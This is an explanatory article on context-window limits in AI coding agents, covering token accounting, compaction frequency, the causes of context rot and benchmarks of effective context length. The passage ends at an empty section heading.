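# Context-window limits in AI coding assistants

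## What fills the context window during a coding session

An AI coding assistant is a program that uses a large language model to write, change and explain software. The assistants in wide use in 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, are usually called coding agents because they read a project's files, run commands and edit code in a loop, without a new prompt at each step. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a session that lasts for hours eventually produces enough text to reach that limit.

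### Basic terms

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. The context is all the text the model receives for one response, including instructions, earlier messages, file contents and test logs. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model accepts for one response.

The harness is the program around the model that assembles the context, runs the tools and manages the history. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are models. A tool is an action the model can request, such as reading a file or running the tests, and the text that comes back is tool output. A turn is one user message and everything the assistant does in response, which may involve dozens of calls to the model.

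### The agent loop

Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* that the model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to supply the full context every time. If an assistant can still use the contents of a file it opened an hour ago, that is because the harness has resent the file's text with every call since.

Most popular agents work the same way. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) finds one core loop in Codex, Claude Code, OpenCode, Goose and Gemini CLI. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) lays out the loop for Pi, another coding agent:

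1. The harness builds a request from the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions), the definitions of the available tools, the project's instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, and the user's message.
2. The model answers with text, with a tool call, or with both.
3. The harness runs the tool and adds the call and its output to the end of the conversation.
4. The harness sends a new request containing the whole conversation so far.
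5. The cycle repeats until the model answers without calling a tool. That ends the turn, and the next user message goes on the end of the same conversation.

Nothing in this cycle removes text, so the history keeps growing. Unless the harness shortens it, the history eventually exceeds the context window and the provider rejects the request. Replacing earlier history with something shorter, usually a summary written by the model, is called compaction.

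*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers logs of 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers. Turns averaged 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls, but the median turn had two tool calls, and one turn in ten had 30 or more. Context grew from one call to the next in 99.6% of Claude Code's calls and 96.6% of Codex's.

### What is there before the first prompt

A coding session starts with part of the context window already filled. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) ran 1,886 releases of five coding agents, each in a fresh environment with an empty project folder, and intercepted the first request each sent to its main model. For Claude Code 2.1.243, the request was 74,078 characters long. The definitions of 20 tools made up 77% of it, the system prompt 13%, and the one-sentence test prompt 0.03%.

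Tool definitions are long because they contain instructions as well as names. The description of one Claude Code tool, which coordinates several agents, has 19,290 characters, more than all the instruction text in the request. Claude Code included it even though the test prompt didn't need it. Request size also varies by product. The latest request that Paixão and colleagues captured from OpenCode had 29,387 characters, while the latest from Qwen Code had 124,873. Requests from four of the five agents had grown since their first release, with Codex's growing by a factor of 7.8.

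Park and colleagues measured about 4,100 tokens for Claude Code's system prompt and 8,700 for its tool definitions, compared with 6,100 and 5,300 for Codex. They also built a bare harness with no system prompt and a single tool for running shell commands, which needed 240 tokens. It solved about as many of 100 benchmark tasks as the commercial products, which easily cost twice as much as the simple harnesses. Much of the extra text in the commercial products is there for the user's experience, such as instructions for presenting results in a terminal, so the comparison does not show that it is useless. But the system prompt and tool definitions take up some 11,000 to 13,000 tokens before the user types anything, and they stay in the context for the whole session.

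### One session in tokens

Anthropic's documentation page *Explore the context window* gives representative token counts for an example session. The user asks Claude Code to fix a bug that logs people out after their access token (a login credential, unrelated to the model's tokens) refreshes. The agent reads four files, searches the project for a function name, explains the fault, edits two files and runs the tests. The counts below are sums of that page's entries.

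| Part of the context after the first turn | Tokens |
|---|---:|
| System prompt | 4,200 |
| The user's and the project's instruction files | 2,120 |
| Saved notes, environment details, lists of extra tools and skills | 1,530 |
| The user's prompt | 45 |
| Contents of four files | 6,900 |
| Search results | 600 |
| Test output | 1,200 |
| Project rules and formatter messages that load automatically | 890 |
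| The assistant's explanation, edits and summary | 2,200 |
| **Total** | **19,685** |

Tool output (the files, search results and test log) totals 8,700 tokens, which is 44% of the context and 74% of the tokens added during the turn. The user sees little of it, because the terminal shows only a one-line notice when the agent reads a file, while the model receives the full text.

The walkthrough has no entry for Claude Code's built-in tool definitions. Adding the figure from Park and colleagues would raise the total to roughly 28,400 tokens and lower tool output's share to about 31%. The fixed part makes up a smaller share as the session goes on, because it stays the same size while tool output accumulates.

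Measurements of longer runs show that tool output takes up most of the context. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) sorted everything in the working context of 55 automated coding runs, each an attempt to fix a reported bug in an open-source project. On average, command results and other tool feedback made up 55.5% of the text, and views of source files, which the study counts separately, made up another 28.3%. Counting both as tool output brings the total to about 84%. The mix varied widely between tasks, with command results and feedback alone ranging from 23% to 78% across the middle 80% of them. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) similarly found that operations that read code accounted for 76.1% of token use in a simple agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same kind of bug report.

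A single tool output can be very large. In the agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), running a long test suite could add 30,000 tokens to the context in one tool call. Before the developers began trimming outputs, a typical session overflowed the context window after 15 to 20 turns.

Much of this text has no visible later use. Park and colleagues counted a line of tool output in their benchmark runs as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a file path or a number. The agents used 27% of tool-output tokens by this measure, and 36% of outputs went entirely unused. The test probably undercounts use, since a model can learn from a line it never mentions, for instance that a function does not exist in a certain file. The main cause they identify for the unused text is that agents often read a whole file or a long list of search results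 to find a few relevant lines, and the harness then keeps all of it.

### The arithmetic of re-sending

Because the harness sends the whole history with every call, the total number of tokens sent grows much faster than the conversation does. Suppose each call adds 2,000 tokens. The first call sends 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000, and the hundredth 200,000. The hundred calls together have sent

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10,100,000 tokens.

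If each call adds *a* tokens, then *n* calls send *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. At 2,000 tokens per call, doubling a session from 100 to 200 calls roughly quadruples the total, to 40.2 million. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) likewise defines the input cost of an agent's run as the sum, over all calls, of everything that came before each one. Every call also resends the fixed opening. Claude Code's system prompt and tool definitions take up 12,800 tokens, which adds another 1.28 million over 100 calls.

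Only the latest request, 200,000 tokens in the example, counts toward the context-window limit. The 10.1 million tokens are the total the provider has processed across all requests, which affects cost and speed. Providers lower the cost with a prompt cache, which stores the unchanged opening of the context and re-reads it at a reduced price, but cached text takes up as much of the window as any other text.

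The assumed 2,000 tokens is close to the growth measured in practice. Among calls whose context grew, Zhu and colleagues found an average increase of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. Across the whole collection, the models read 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 187 million, or nearly 300 read for each one written.

Making many small tool calls late in a session uses a lot of input tokens. A search that returns three lines still requires a new model call, and if the history is 100,000 tokens long, the harness sends all of it again. In the benchmark runs that Park and colleagues studied, searching for files took up about 43% of model calls. An agent can avoid some of this repetition by requesting several independent files in one model call, but the agents in the TraceLab logs averaged only 1.2 tool calls per model call.

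### Window sizes in late 2026

The largest windows now hold about a million tokens. Anthropic's current Claude Code documentation lists a one-million-token window for Opus 4.6 and later, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and later, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable models, with availability depending on the user's plan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens. That window holds both input and output, so a request may contain at most 922,000 tokens, leaving 128,000 for the reply.

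Coding assistants often set a context limit below the model's maximum. On 12 October 2026, OpenAI raised the default context length for GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex from 272,000 to 500,000 tokens, with one million available to users who change the setting. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in the Chinese news report *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k* (IT之家, 2026), called 500,000 the best balance for most users and said the change would make compaction much less frequent. Claude Code compacts automatically as the context nears its limit, at a point that depends on the model and configuration. Users can set an earlier point, and the `/context` command shows how full the window is and what is filling it.

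The TraceLab averages are 8.8 model calls per turn and about 1,700 new tokens per call, so a turn adds roughly 15,000 tokens. At that rate, a 200,000-token window would fill after about 12 turns, a 500,000-token window after a little over 30, and a million-token window after about 65. A few large test logs would fill any of these windows considerably sooner. Performance also often falls as the context grows, an effect known as context rot, so the model may use the context poorly even when the window has room left.

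### How often windows fill in practice

Most sessions never get near the limit. In the TraceLab logs, the median session was a single turn with 25 tool calls. The median model call still carried about 119,000 tokens of history, because a minority of long sessions contained most of the model calls.

The anonymised logs do not contain the text of the conversations, so Zhu and colleagues had to infer compaction from changes in context size. They counted a compaction when the context fell by at least 64,000 tokens in one step from near the session's peak and did not quickly return to its earlier size. By this definition, 120 of 2,676 Claude Code sessions (4.5%) and 292 of 1,589 Codex sessions (18.4%) had at least one compaction. Those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each. In 86.5% of cases, the compaction came while the agent was partway through its own work, with no new message from the user.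 The method would miss a user who compacts early, for example at 50,000 tokens, because the drop would be too small to count.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap between the two products to Codex's smaller window, and request sizes are consistent with that explanation. In Codex, 99% of calls read no more than 231,000 tokens of cached history, whereas the same measure for Claude Code reached 918,000. Window sizes also changed during the log collection, which ran from September 2025 to June 2026. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced that Claude Code would default to a million tokens for Opus 4.6 on several paid plans. Willison (2026) dates the announcement to 13 March 2026, roughly two-thirds of the way through the collection. The 4.5% therefore mixes sessions under different limits. The Codex figure predates the new 500,000-token default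 and is probably too high for Codex today, unless its users have responded with longer sessions.

All 43 developers recorded their own daily work, and the paper comes from a computer systems research group. Its authors warn that the results may not apply to other organisations or ways of working. Other collections suggest that context length depends heavily on whose sessions are sampled. The Claude Code sessions in *TraceDance* (2026) ended with an average context of 62,309 tokens. Park and colleagues report an average length of 99,000 tokens for the TraceLab sessions and 140,000 for a second public collection of 14,036 real sessions.

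Benchmark runs are shorter still. On the software-repair tasks that Park and colleagues ran, runs used 19,000 to 62,000 tokens, depending on the model and the test set. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of benchmark tasks reached the limit of a 262,144-token window. A benchmark task is usually one isolated request, so a good score is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in its fifth hour on the same project.

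Participants in a four-hour workshop for curators of the Gene Ontology, a database that records what genes do, filled their context windows much more often. *Agents for Everyone* (Carbon, Moxon and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 people attended on 14 April 2026 and used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 for four exercises, from creating simple files to correcting a model of a biological pathway. The logs contain 71 compactions across 32 of the 37 participants. Three participants ran out of context entirely and carried on in a continuation session.

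Carbon and colleagues give the model's window as one million tokens, but their figures suggest a much lower working limit. Filling a million-token window 71 times takes 71 million tokens, so each of the agents' 5,816 tool calls would have had to add more than 12,000 tokens. With a limit of 200,000, each call would have added about 2,400, which is close to the growth in the TraceLab logs. The workshop's spending also suggests a lower limit. At Opus 4.6's list price of $5 per million input tokens, sending 71 million tokens just once would have cost $355, nearly all of the $374.20 the workshop spent on the model.

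The 86% rate is also partly due to how people worked. The organisers had advised participants to clear or compact the conversation between exercises, but many didn't, so material from all four exercises accumulated in one history. Participants may have started some of the 71 compactions manually. Most participants were biologists following set exercises, so their rate is weak evidence of how often a professional programmer's window fills.

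## Why a model can hold text and still not use it

A model can repeat a passage from its context word for word and still fail to use it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that inserted essays between the description and the question of multiple-choice problems until the input was 30,000 tokens long. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, could still copy 970 of 1,000 problems exactly, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%.

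Researchers have proposed several causes for context rot: the way attention is computed, the position of the text, a shortage of long training examples, and interference from text that resembles or contradicts the relevant part. The most direct experimental evidence is for interference.

### How attention works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. For each token, a head scores how relevant every earlier token is, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes on a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens. When an agent writes a call to a function, for example, some heads should put most of their weight on the line that defines the function.

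The conversion uses the softmax formula. If the tokens have scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the weight of token *i* is

*w*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + … + e^(*s*ₙ)).

The exponentials give much more weight to tokens with high scores. But the weights add up to a fixed total, so every added token reduces the weight of the others, even if it is irrelevant to the task.

If an idealised attention head gives one relevant token a score of 10 and *n* other tokens a score of 0, the relevant token's weight is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + *n*), since e⁰ is 1 and e¹⁰ is about 22,026.

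| Other tokens in the context | Weight of the relevant token | Score it would need to keep a weight of 0.96 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 14.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 16.9 |

The last column follows a general rule in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) that the relevant token keeps its attention weight only if its lead over the other tokens grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

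Real models do better than this, partly because they have hundreds of heads, and several of them can find the same fact. Training can also teach a head to score unrelated tokens far below the relevant one. A model can sometimes use a token even when its weight is small. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a later step rescales each layer's output, which can restore a diluted signal as long as few tokens compete with it.

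The example still suggests that a few tokens scoring nearly as high as the right one can do more harm than a lot of unrelated text. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured the scores in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in the small group of heads that retrieve information from the context. The passage with the answer scored 7 to 10 points higher than unrelated filler, but only 2 to 3 points higher than passages on the same topic that lacked the answer. The example's 10-point gap is therefore at the top of the measured range for unrelated text. In the example, 100 tokens scoring 7.5 would add about 181,000 to the bottom of the fraction, which is more than 100,000 unrelated tokens would add.

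### Dilution measured inside a model

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a small model to name the document in its context that answers a question. When they enlarged the collection from 500 documents to 10,000, or roughly a million tokens, accuracy on one question set fell from 95.8% to 0.2%. In the layer where the model selects its answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total output shrank by only about a third, because information from wrong documents had replaced information from the right one.

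Some heads could still find the right document when the model as a whole could not. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer ranked the right document first for 33% of questions, while the model named it for 18.8%. Gollapudi and colleagues then changed the attention calculation so that scores grew with the size of the collection, and limited the later layers to a shortlist of 256 documents. Accuracy at 10,000 documents rose to about 20%, roughly the same as a conventional search model of the same size. Because these changes recovered much of the lost accuracy, dilution was a cause of the failure in this model.

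The experiment does not isolate length, however. Each question had 24 near-miss documents in the full collection, and the 500-document version would have included, on average, less than one of them. Growing the collection therefore added near-miss documents as well as tokens. The model had also trained on only 256 documents at a time. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model with no training for this task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test, but nobody outside Google can inspect its attention. That is why most evidence of this kind comes from small open models.

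### Position and distance

The best-known finding about position in the context is now mainly of historical interest. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which held the answer, and varied that passage's place in the list. Models did best when it came first or last, and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of questions correctly when given only the right passage and 56.1% when given none. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst positions, it scored lower than with no passages.

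Later tests found different patterns. *HELMET* (2024) used longer inputs, up to 128,000 tokens, and found that models generally favoured the most recent text and often did better with the middle than with the start. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models with a single fact placed at 11 positions in a long text, and found no notable difference between the positions. The U-shaped curve is therefore a poor guide to what a 2026 model will miss.

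Theorists are still studying why the curve appeared. In a transformer, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the first tokens feed into everything that follows, and this advantage compounds from layer to layer. In a simplified model with only two layers of attention, a token's influence is ln(1/*x*), where *x* is its position as a fraction of the text, which gives 4.6 at 1% of the way through and 0.69 at the halfway point. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) traces position effects to this restriction and to the way models encode position. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) include residual connections in their analysis. These carry a token's own information directly from layer to layer and so favour the end of the text.

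In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) found the U shape in an untrained 24-layer network with random weights. Chowdhury measured how strongly the output responded to a change at each position, not whether it was correct, and does not claim that training can't overcome the bias. The later benchmark results suggest that training can largely overcome it.

Distance between tokens can also disturb attention scores. Many models use rotary position embedding, which marks position by rotating pairs of numbers in each token's representation, some quickly and others slowly. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, show that the fast rotations can reverse which of two tokens an attention head scores higher when only the distance changes. The slow rotations change the scores too little to tell neighbouring positions apart. Under certain conditions, there is a context length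 beyond which a given comparison must have at least one of these faults. Rescaling the fast components without retraining raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because this was a direct intervention, it is stronger evidence than a correlation.

### Few long examples in training

Models may also use long contexts badly because they saw few of them in training. MPT-30B-Instruct, one of the models in *Lost in the Middle*, was trained on a trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048, then on only 50 billion in sequences of 8,192, its full window.

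*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) tests this explanation by adding the kind of training that might be missing. The study trained the open model Mistral-7B on generated questions whose answers depended on segments of about 128 tokens, placed anywhere in contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The resulting model lost far less information from the middle of its context. Training can therefore reduce the problem, but this result does not prove that a shortage of long examples caused it.

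### Similar but wrong passages

Gao and colleagues filled 128,000-token contexts with passages and varied how many were on the question's topic but lacked the answer, keeping the total length the same. The first 10% of these on-topic passages caused a disproportionate share of the drop in performance. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one question set, they caused 58% of the total drop, compared with 10% if the decline had been even. The softmax formula predicts this pattern because a few high-scoring passages already dominate the denominator, so adding more changes it less.

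They also shortened the contexts from 131,000 tokens to 27,000, removing mostly similar passages in one series and mostly random ones in the other. Down to 47,000 tokens, both series improved by nearly the same amount. Removing similar passages worked better than removing random ones only when almost no similar passages remained. So when a context contains many similar passages, shortening it helps whichever passages are removed, but targeting the similar ones helps more only if nearly all of them are removed.

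Chroma's test found the same kind of interference in larger commercial models. A single misleading sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with input length. The size of the effect depends on the set-up, though. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026), replacing similar passages with unrelated ones raised a Qwen model's score by 4.5 points when each passage was 50 words long, but did not raise it when each was 80 words long.

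All of these experiments used question answering or lookup, and none used code. Coding sessions probably have the same problem, since a search for a function name returns callers, tests and similarly named functions that all resemble the definition the agent needs.

### Whether length alone does harm

Du and colleagues argue that longer input lowers a model's accuracy even when nothing in it is distracting. They replaced the filler essays with blank space, and in another version hid the filler from attention. On HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 57.3% to 7.3% with 30,000 hidden tokens. With blank space, it fell by 19.4 points, while OpenAI's GPT-4o lost only 3.1 points with the same amount.

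Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that reading. In a lookup task with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy stayed at 96% to 99% after 32,000 tokens of random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence were added. Hiding the same filler from attention cut accuracy to between 48% and 54%. Hidden tokens leave a long gap in the position numbering, and such gaps never occur in training, so the gap itself may cause the drop. Blank space also lowered accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, about 4,000 tokens of it reduced the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while ordinary neutral text reduced it only to 57.5%.

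Liu's results weaken the case that length alone is to blame, but they don't settle the question. The lookup task needs no reasoning, the models tested on it had at most 3 billion parameters, and Liu did not test visible neutral text on the multiple-choice questions beyond about 4,000 tokens. Neutral text is also rare in real coding sessions, where most of the added text concerns the same project.

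### Outdated and contradictory text

Suppose that at turn 2 an agent reads a file that defines `get_user(id)`, then lists the places that call it. At turn 5 the user asks for a second required argument, and the agent changes the definition to `get_user(id, tenant)`. The file on disk is now correct, but the harness still sends the old definition, calls and test output with every request. If 12 lines in the history show the old form and three show the new one, an attention head that scores all 15 equally gives the old form 80% of the weight it puts on them. At turn 20 the agent may write a call with one argument. Reading the file again would add a current copy, but the outdated ones would stay in the history.

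This example is an inference from simpler tests. Liu found that accuracy was 97% to 100% when no other statement gave a different value for the item in question, and fell to between 25% and 52% when at least one did. Part of that drop is an artefact of the test, because nothing in the text showed which of the conflicting values was right.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, removed the ambiguity by asking for the most recent value. Their text updated 46 items between 3 and 400 times each. Accuracy fell steadily as updates accumulated, and the wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same item. Labelling those values as outdated and telling the model to ignore them helped only slightly. Accuracy fell less in larger models, but a larger context window made no significant difference. Medium-sized and large models had perfect accuracy at three updates per item, which suggests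 that a function signature that changes once should be easy to track. The risk should be greater for code that the agent rewrites many times in one session.

An agent can also follow outdated text after noticing that it conflicts with the code. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects whose instruction file asked for one convention while the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway, so diluted attention can't explain the result. Xu and Wu attribute it to training, since developers train models to give instructions priority and the harness presents the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Adding one sentence that gave existing code precedence raised the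 share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

In the signature example, the model sees both versions mainly as tool output, so this priority would not favour the old one. It would favour the old signature if that also appeared in the project's instruction file.

How much harm outdated text does depends partly on whether the resulting mistake produces an error. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes agents that followed an outdated test command into a folder that no longer existed. The command failed, and the agents typically recovered within a few extra tool calls. In a case from *Codified Context* (2026), a specification for a game's combat system still named data fields that the developers had replaced. The agent connected the damage calculation to the old fields, and the code looked valid until testing exposed the mistake.

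## How to measure the length a model can use

The losses described above vary with the model, the task and the kind of text in the context, so the usable length has to be measured with a test rather than taken from a product page. The result depends heavily on what the test requires the model to do.

### Effective context length

The effective context length is the longest context at which a model still meets a stated reliability level on a stated kind of task. If *p*(*L*) is the model's pass rate with *L* tokens of context, and *θ* is the lowest acceptable pass rate, the effective context length is

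the largest *L* such that *p*(*L*′) ≥ *θ* for every length *L*′ up to *L*.

The number has no definite value until someone has fixed the model, the task and *θ*.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applies this idea to three sizes of the open model family Qwen3. The models had to track a variable through six steps in contexts of roughly 2,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 28,000 tokens, with 30 trials at each length. The 8-billion-parameter model was less accurate by 16,000 tokens, while the 14- and 32-billion versions stayed correct up to 28,000, the longest length tested. The published curve omits the 8,000-token result, so the small model's decline could have begun anywhere between 2,000 and 16,000. With so few lengths tested, it makes sense to report the two between which the pass rate crosses the threshold, called a bracket.

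A model can also get all thirty trials right by luck. One that is right 90% of the time will do so in about 4% of attempts (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The result also depends on the hardware and serving software, so the same model may have different effective lengths at two providers.

Many users of coding agents follow a simpler rule and become cautious once the window is about 40% full. Grabowski (2026), in *The Spec Growth Engine*, calls this a rule of thumb from practice and not a proven threshold. The rule isn't tied to a task or a pass rate, and the number of tokens it allows changes with the window setting. When OpenAI raised Codex's default context in October, the 40% mark rose from 109,000 to 200,000 tokens, although the model had not changed.

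### Planted-fact tests

In the simplest length test, known as a needle in a haystack, the tester inserts one sentence into a long unrelated text and asks the model about it. The question usually repeats words from the sentence, so the model can find it by matching them. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) describes a version for code, in which Qwen's developers inserted a simple function at various places in a code repository and had the model reproduce it at the end. Qwen2.5-Coder could do this at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. A model that fails such a test can't be trusted with long files, but passing is much weaker evidence that it can be, because copying a function is easier than calling it correctly from another module.

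Planting several facts makes the test harder. In multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), the context is a long conversation in which a user makes many similar requests, and the model must return the reply to a particular one, such as the third. A coding agent has a comparable problem when its history contains several versions of the same function and it needs the latest. Other test collections, such as RULER, combine many task types. Hsieh and colleagues built RULER in 2024 to check the context sizes that developers claim for their models, and *LoCoBench* (2025) reports that it revealed gaps in performance.

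NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, removes the words that the question and the planted sentence share. In one example from Chroma, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the planted sentence mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki to connect the two. Accuracy on NoLiMa drops significantly as the context grows. However, 72.4% of its question pairs need outside knowledge of this kind, so the benchmark measures knowledge and search together. A coding agent faces a similar task when a bug report describes a symptom without naming the faulty function.

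### Chroma's test of 18 models

Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, tried to vary input length while keeping the task the same. It tested 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. Each model had to find a planted sentence at eight input lengths. The filler was either Paul Graham's essays or research papers. For each, the researchers wrote one question and eight sentences that answered it, some worded much like the question and others only loosely related. They scored the similarity with five embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings.

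At short lengths, the stronger models found even the loosely related sentences. Accuracy fell as the filler grew, and fell faster when the sentence resembled the question less. Each question and its answer stayed the same at every length, so the difficulty of matching them can't explain the decline.

All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences in the filler essays than when it left them in order. Chroma doesn't explain why. A test that uses shuffled filler will probably overstate how well a model handles coherent text such as source code.

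The most realistic of Chroma's tests used 306 questions about earlier conversations between a user and an assistant. The models answered each question twice, once with the full history, averaging 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, averaging 300. Every model family scored higher on the short version, and reasoning before answering narrowed the gap but did not close it. The Claude models had the widest gap, mostly because they declined to answer when unsure. A pass rate counts both a refusal and a confident wrong answer as failures, although the refusal does less damage in a coding session.

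In another test, the models copied a list of 25 to 10,000 words that were identical except for one. A short script could do this perfectly at any length, but every model got worse as the list grew, and some began to produce words that were not in it. The output was as long as the input, so both filled the context.

Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts work badly, because the alternative is to retrieve only the relevant text. But it published the code for its experiments, and only 69 of 194,480 model calls ended in a refusal to attempt the task. The study's larger limitations are that none of its tasks involved code and that the models it tested are now well behind current ones.

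### Scores for the models of 2026

The million-token windows of current models show only how much text the provider accepts. Scores by context length are available for models from earlier in the year, and they show how outdated the older findings are and which parts still hold.

A single planted fact is now close to solved for the best models. The company blog CodingFleet collected these scores, all at one million tokens:

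| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One planted fact | 96% | 89% | 99% | 78% |
| Eight planted facts | 74% | 56% | 89% | 41% |

The second row doesn't necessarily mean that extra facts confuse a model. A model that had to find all eight and found each independently 96% of the time would succeed in 0.96⁸ = 72% of cases, about what GPT-5.5 scored. The figures are second-hand, and at least one elsewhere in the same collection seems to be mislabeled. It lists a score of 26.3% on MRCR at a million tokens for Gemini 3 Deep Think, but R&D World, citing Google's evaluation card, attributes that score to Gemini 3 Pro.

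Gemini 3 Pro's 26.3% was down from 77% at 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens, and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 32.2%. All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* also reports a decline between the two Claude models, but says Opus 4.7 was better at software engineering. A model can get worse at finding planted facts while getting better at the work a coding assistant does, at least on tests of ordinary length.

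GraphWalks, a test from OpenAI, fills the context with a list of links between nodes and has the model trace a route outward from a starting node. The score, F1, combines the share of listed nodes that are correct with the share of correct nodes that the model listed. The website Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million, while Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. CodingFleet reports a score of about 40 for Opus 4.6 at one million tokens. If the tests were set up the same way, the score at that length almost doubled in a few model versions.

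Chroma's finding that scores fall with length still held for these models in the first half of 2026. The sizes of the drops it measured are out of date, and so is any fixed number of tokens taken from tests of that period. Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 need to be measured separately, and the reversal between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 shows that a newer version doesn't always score higher.

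### Coding tasks

*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on understanding and repairing code in contexts of up to a million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 29% to 3%, and Qwen2.5's from 70.2% to 40%. According to Grabowski, Claude's drop occurred between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the test design is still useful. According to *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026), the question-answering part repeats each question with code contexts from 32,000 to a million tokens, so only the amount of surrounding code changes. Each question has four options, so scores should be compared with the 25% that guessing earns, not with zero.

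*WitnessGym* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well coding agents prove that a reported bug is real. The researchers inserted bugs into six Java projects and gave each agent the project, a description of the type of bug and its location. The agent then had to write a test that exposed the bug when run. To compare lengths, the researchers took 400 cases of a single bug type, an inverted condition, and divided them into four groups of 100 by the number of distinct functions that the original test passed through. The agents attempted every case both with and without a list of those functions.

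| Functions involved | Codex with GPT-5.4, list given | Codex, no list | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, list given | Claude Code, no list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–40 | 80% | 80% | 76% | 72% |
| 41–70 | 76% | 72% | 68% | 64% |
| 71–120 | 64% | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| 121–150 | 52% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

With 100 cases per group, each Codex score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so a fall of 28 points is much larger than chance would explain. The usable length also depends on the success rate required. By the table's scores, someone who wants Codex to succeed 75% of the time when given the list would stop at 70 functions, while someone who accepts 60% could go up to 120.

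These lengths are measured in functions, not tokens, so the drop from 80% to 52% can't be converted into an effective context length. Scores fell just as steeply when the prompt contained no list of functions, so the extra text in the prompt did not cause the decline. Qi and colleagues attribute the decline to the amount of program state that an agent must rebuild before the bug appears.

The way testers score a long task can change the result as much as the task's length. *Staying on Task* (2026) covers seven models, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which processed long documents with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. At the longest setting, the prompt averaged about 65,000 tokens and the required output about 61,000. Under the strictest measure, a document counted as complete only if every item in the output was correct. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 of 240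 documents, and four of the seven models completed none. A model that was 99.9% accurate on each item would complete only about 37% of 1,000-item documents without an error. Small error rates add up in the same way when an agent renames a function across hundreds of files.

### Why longer cases may also be harder cases

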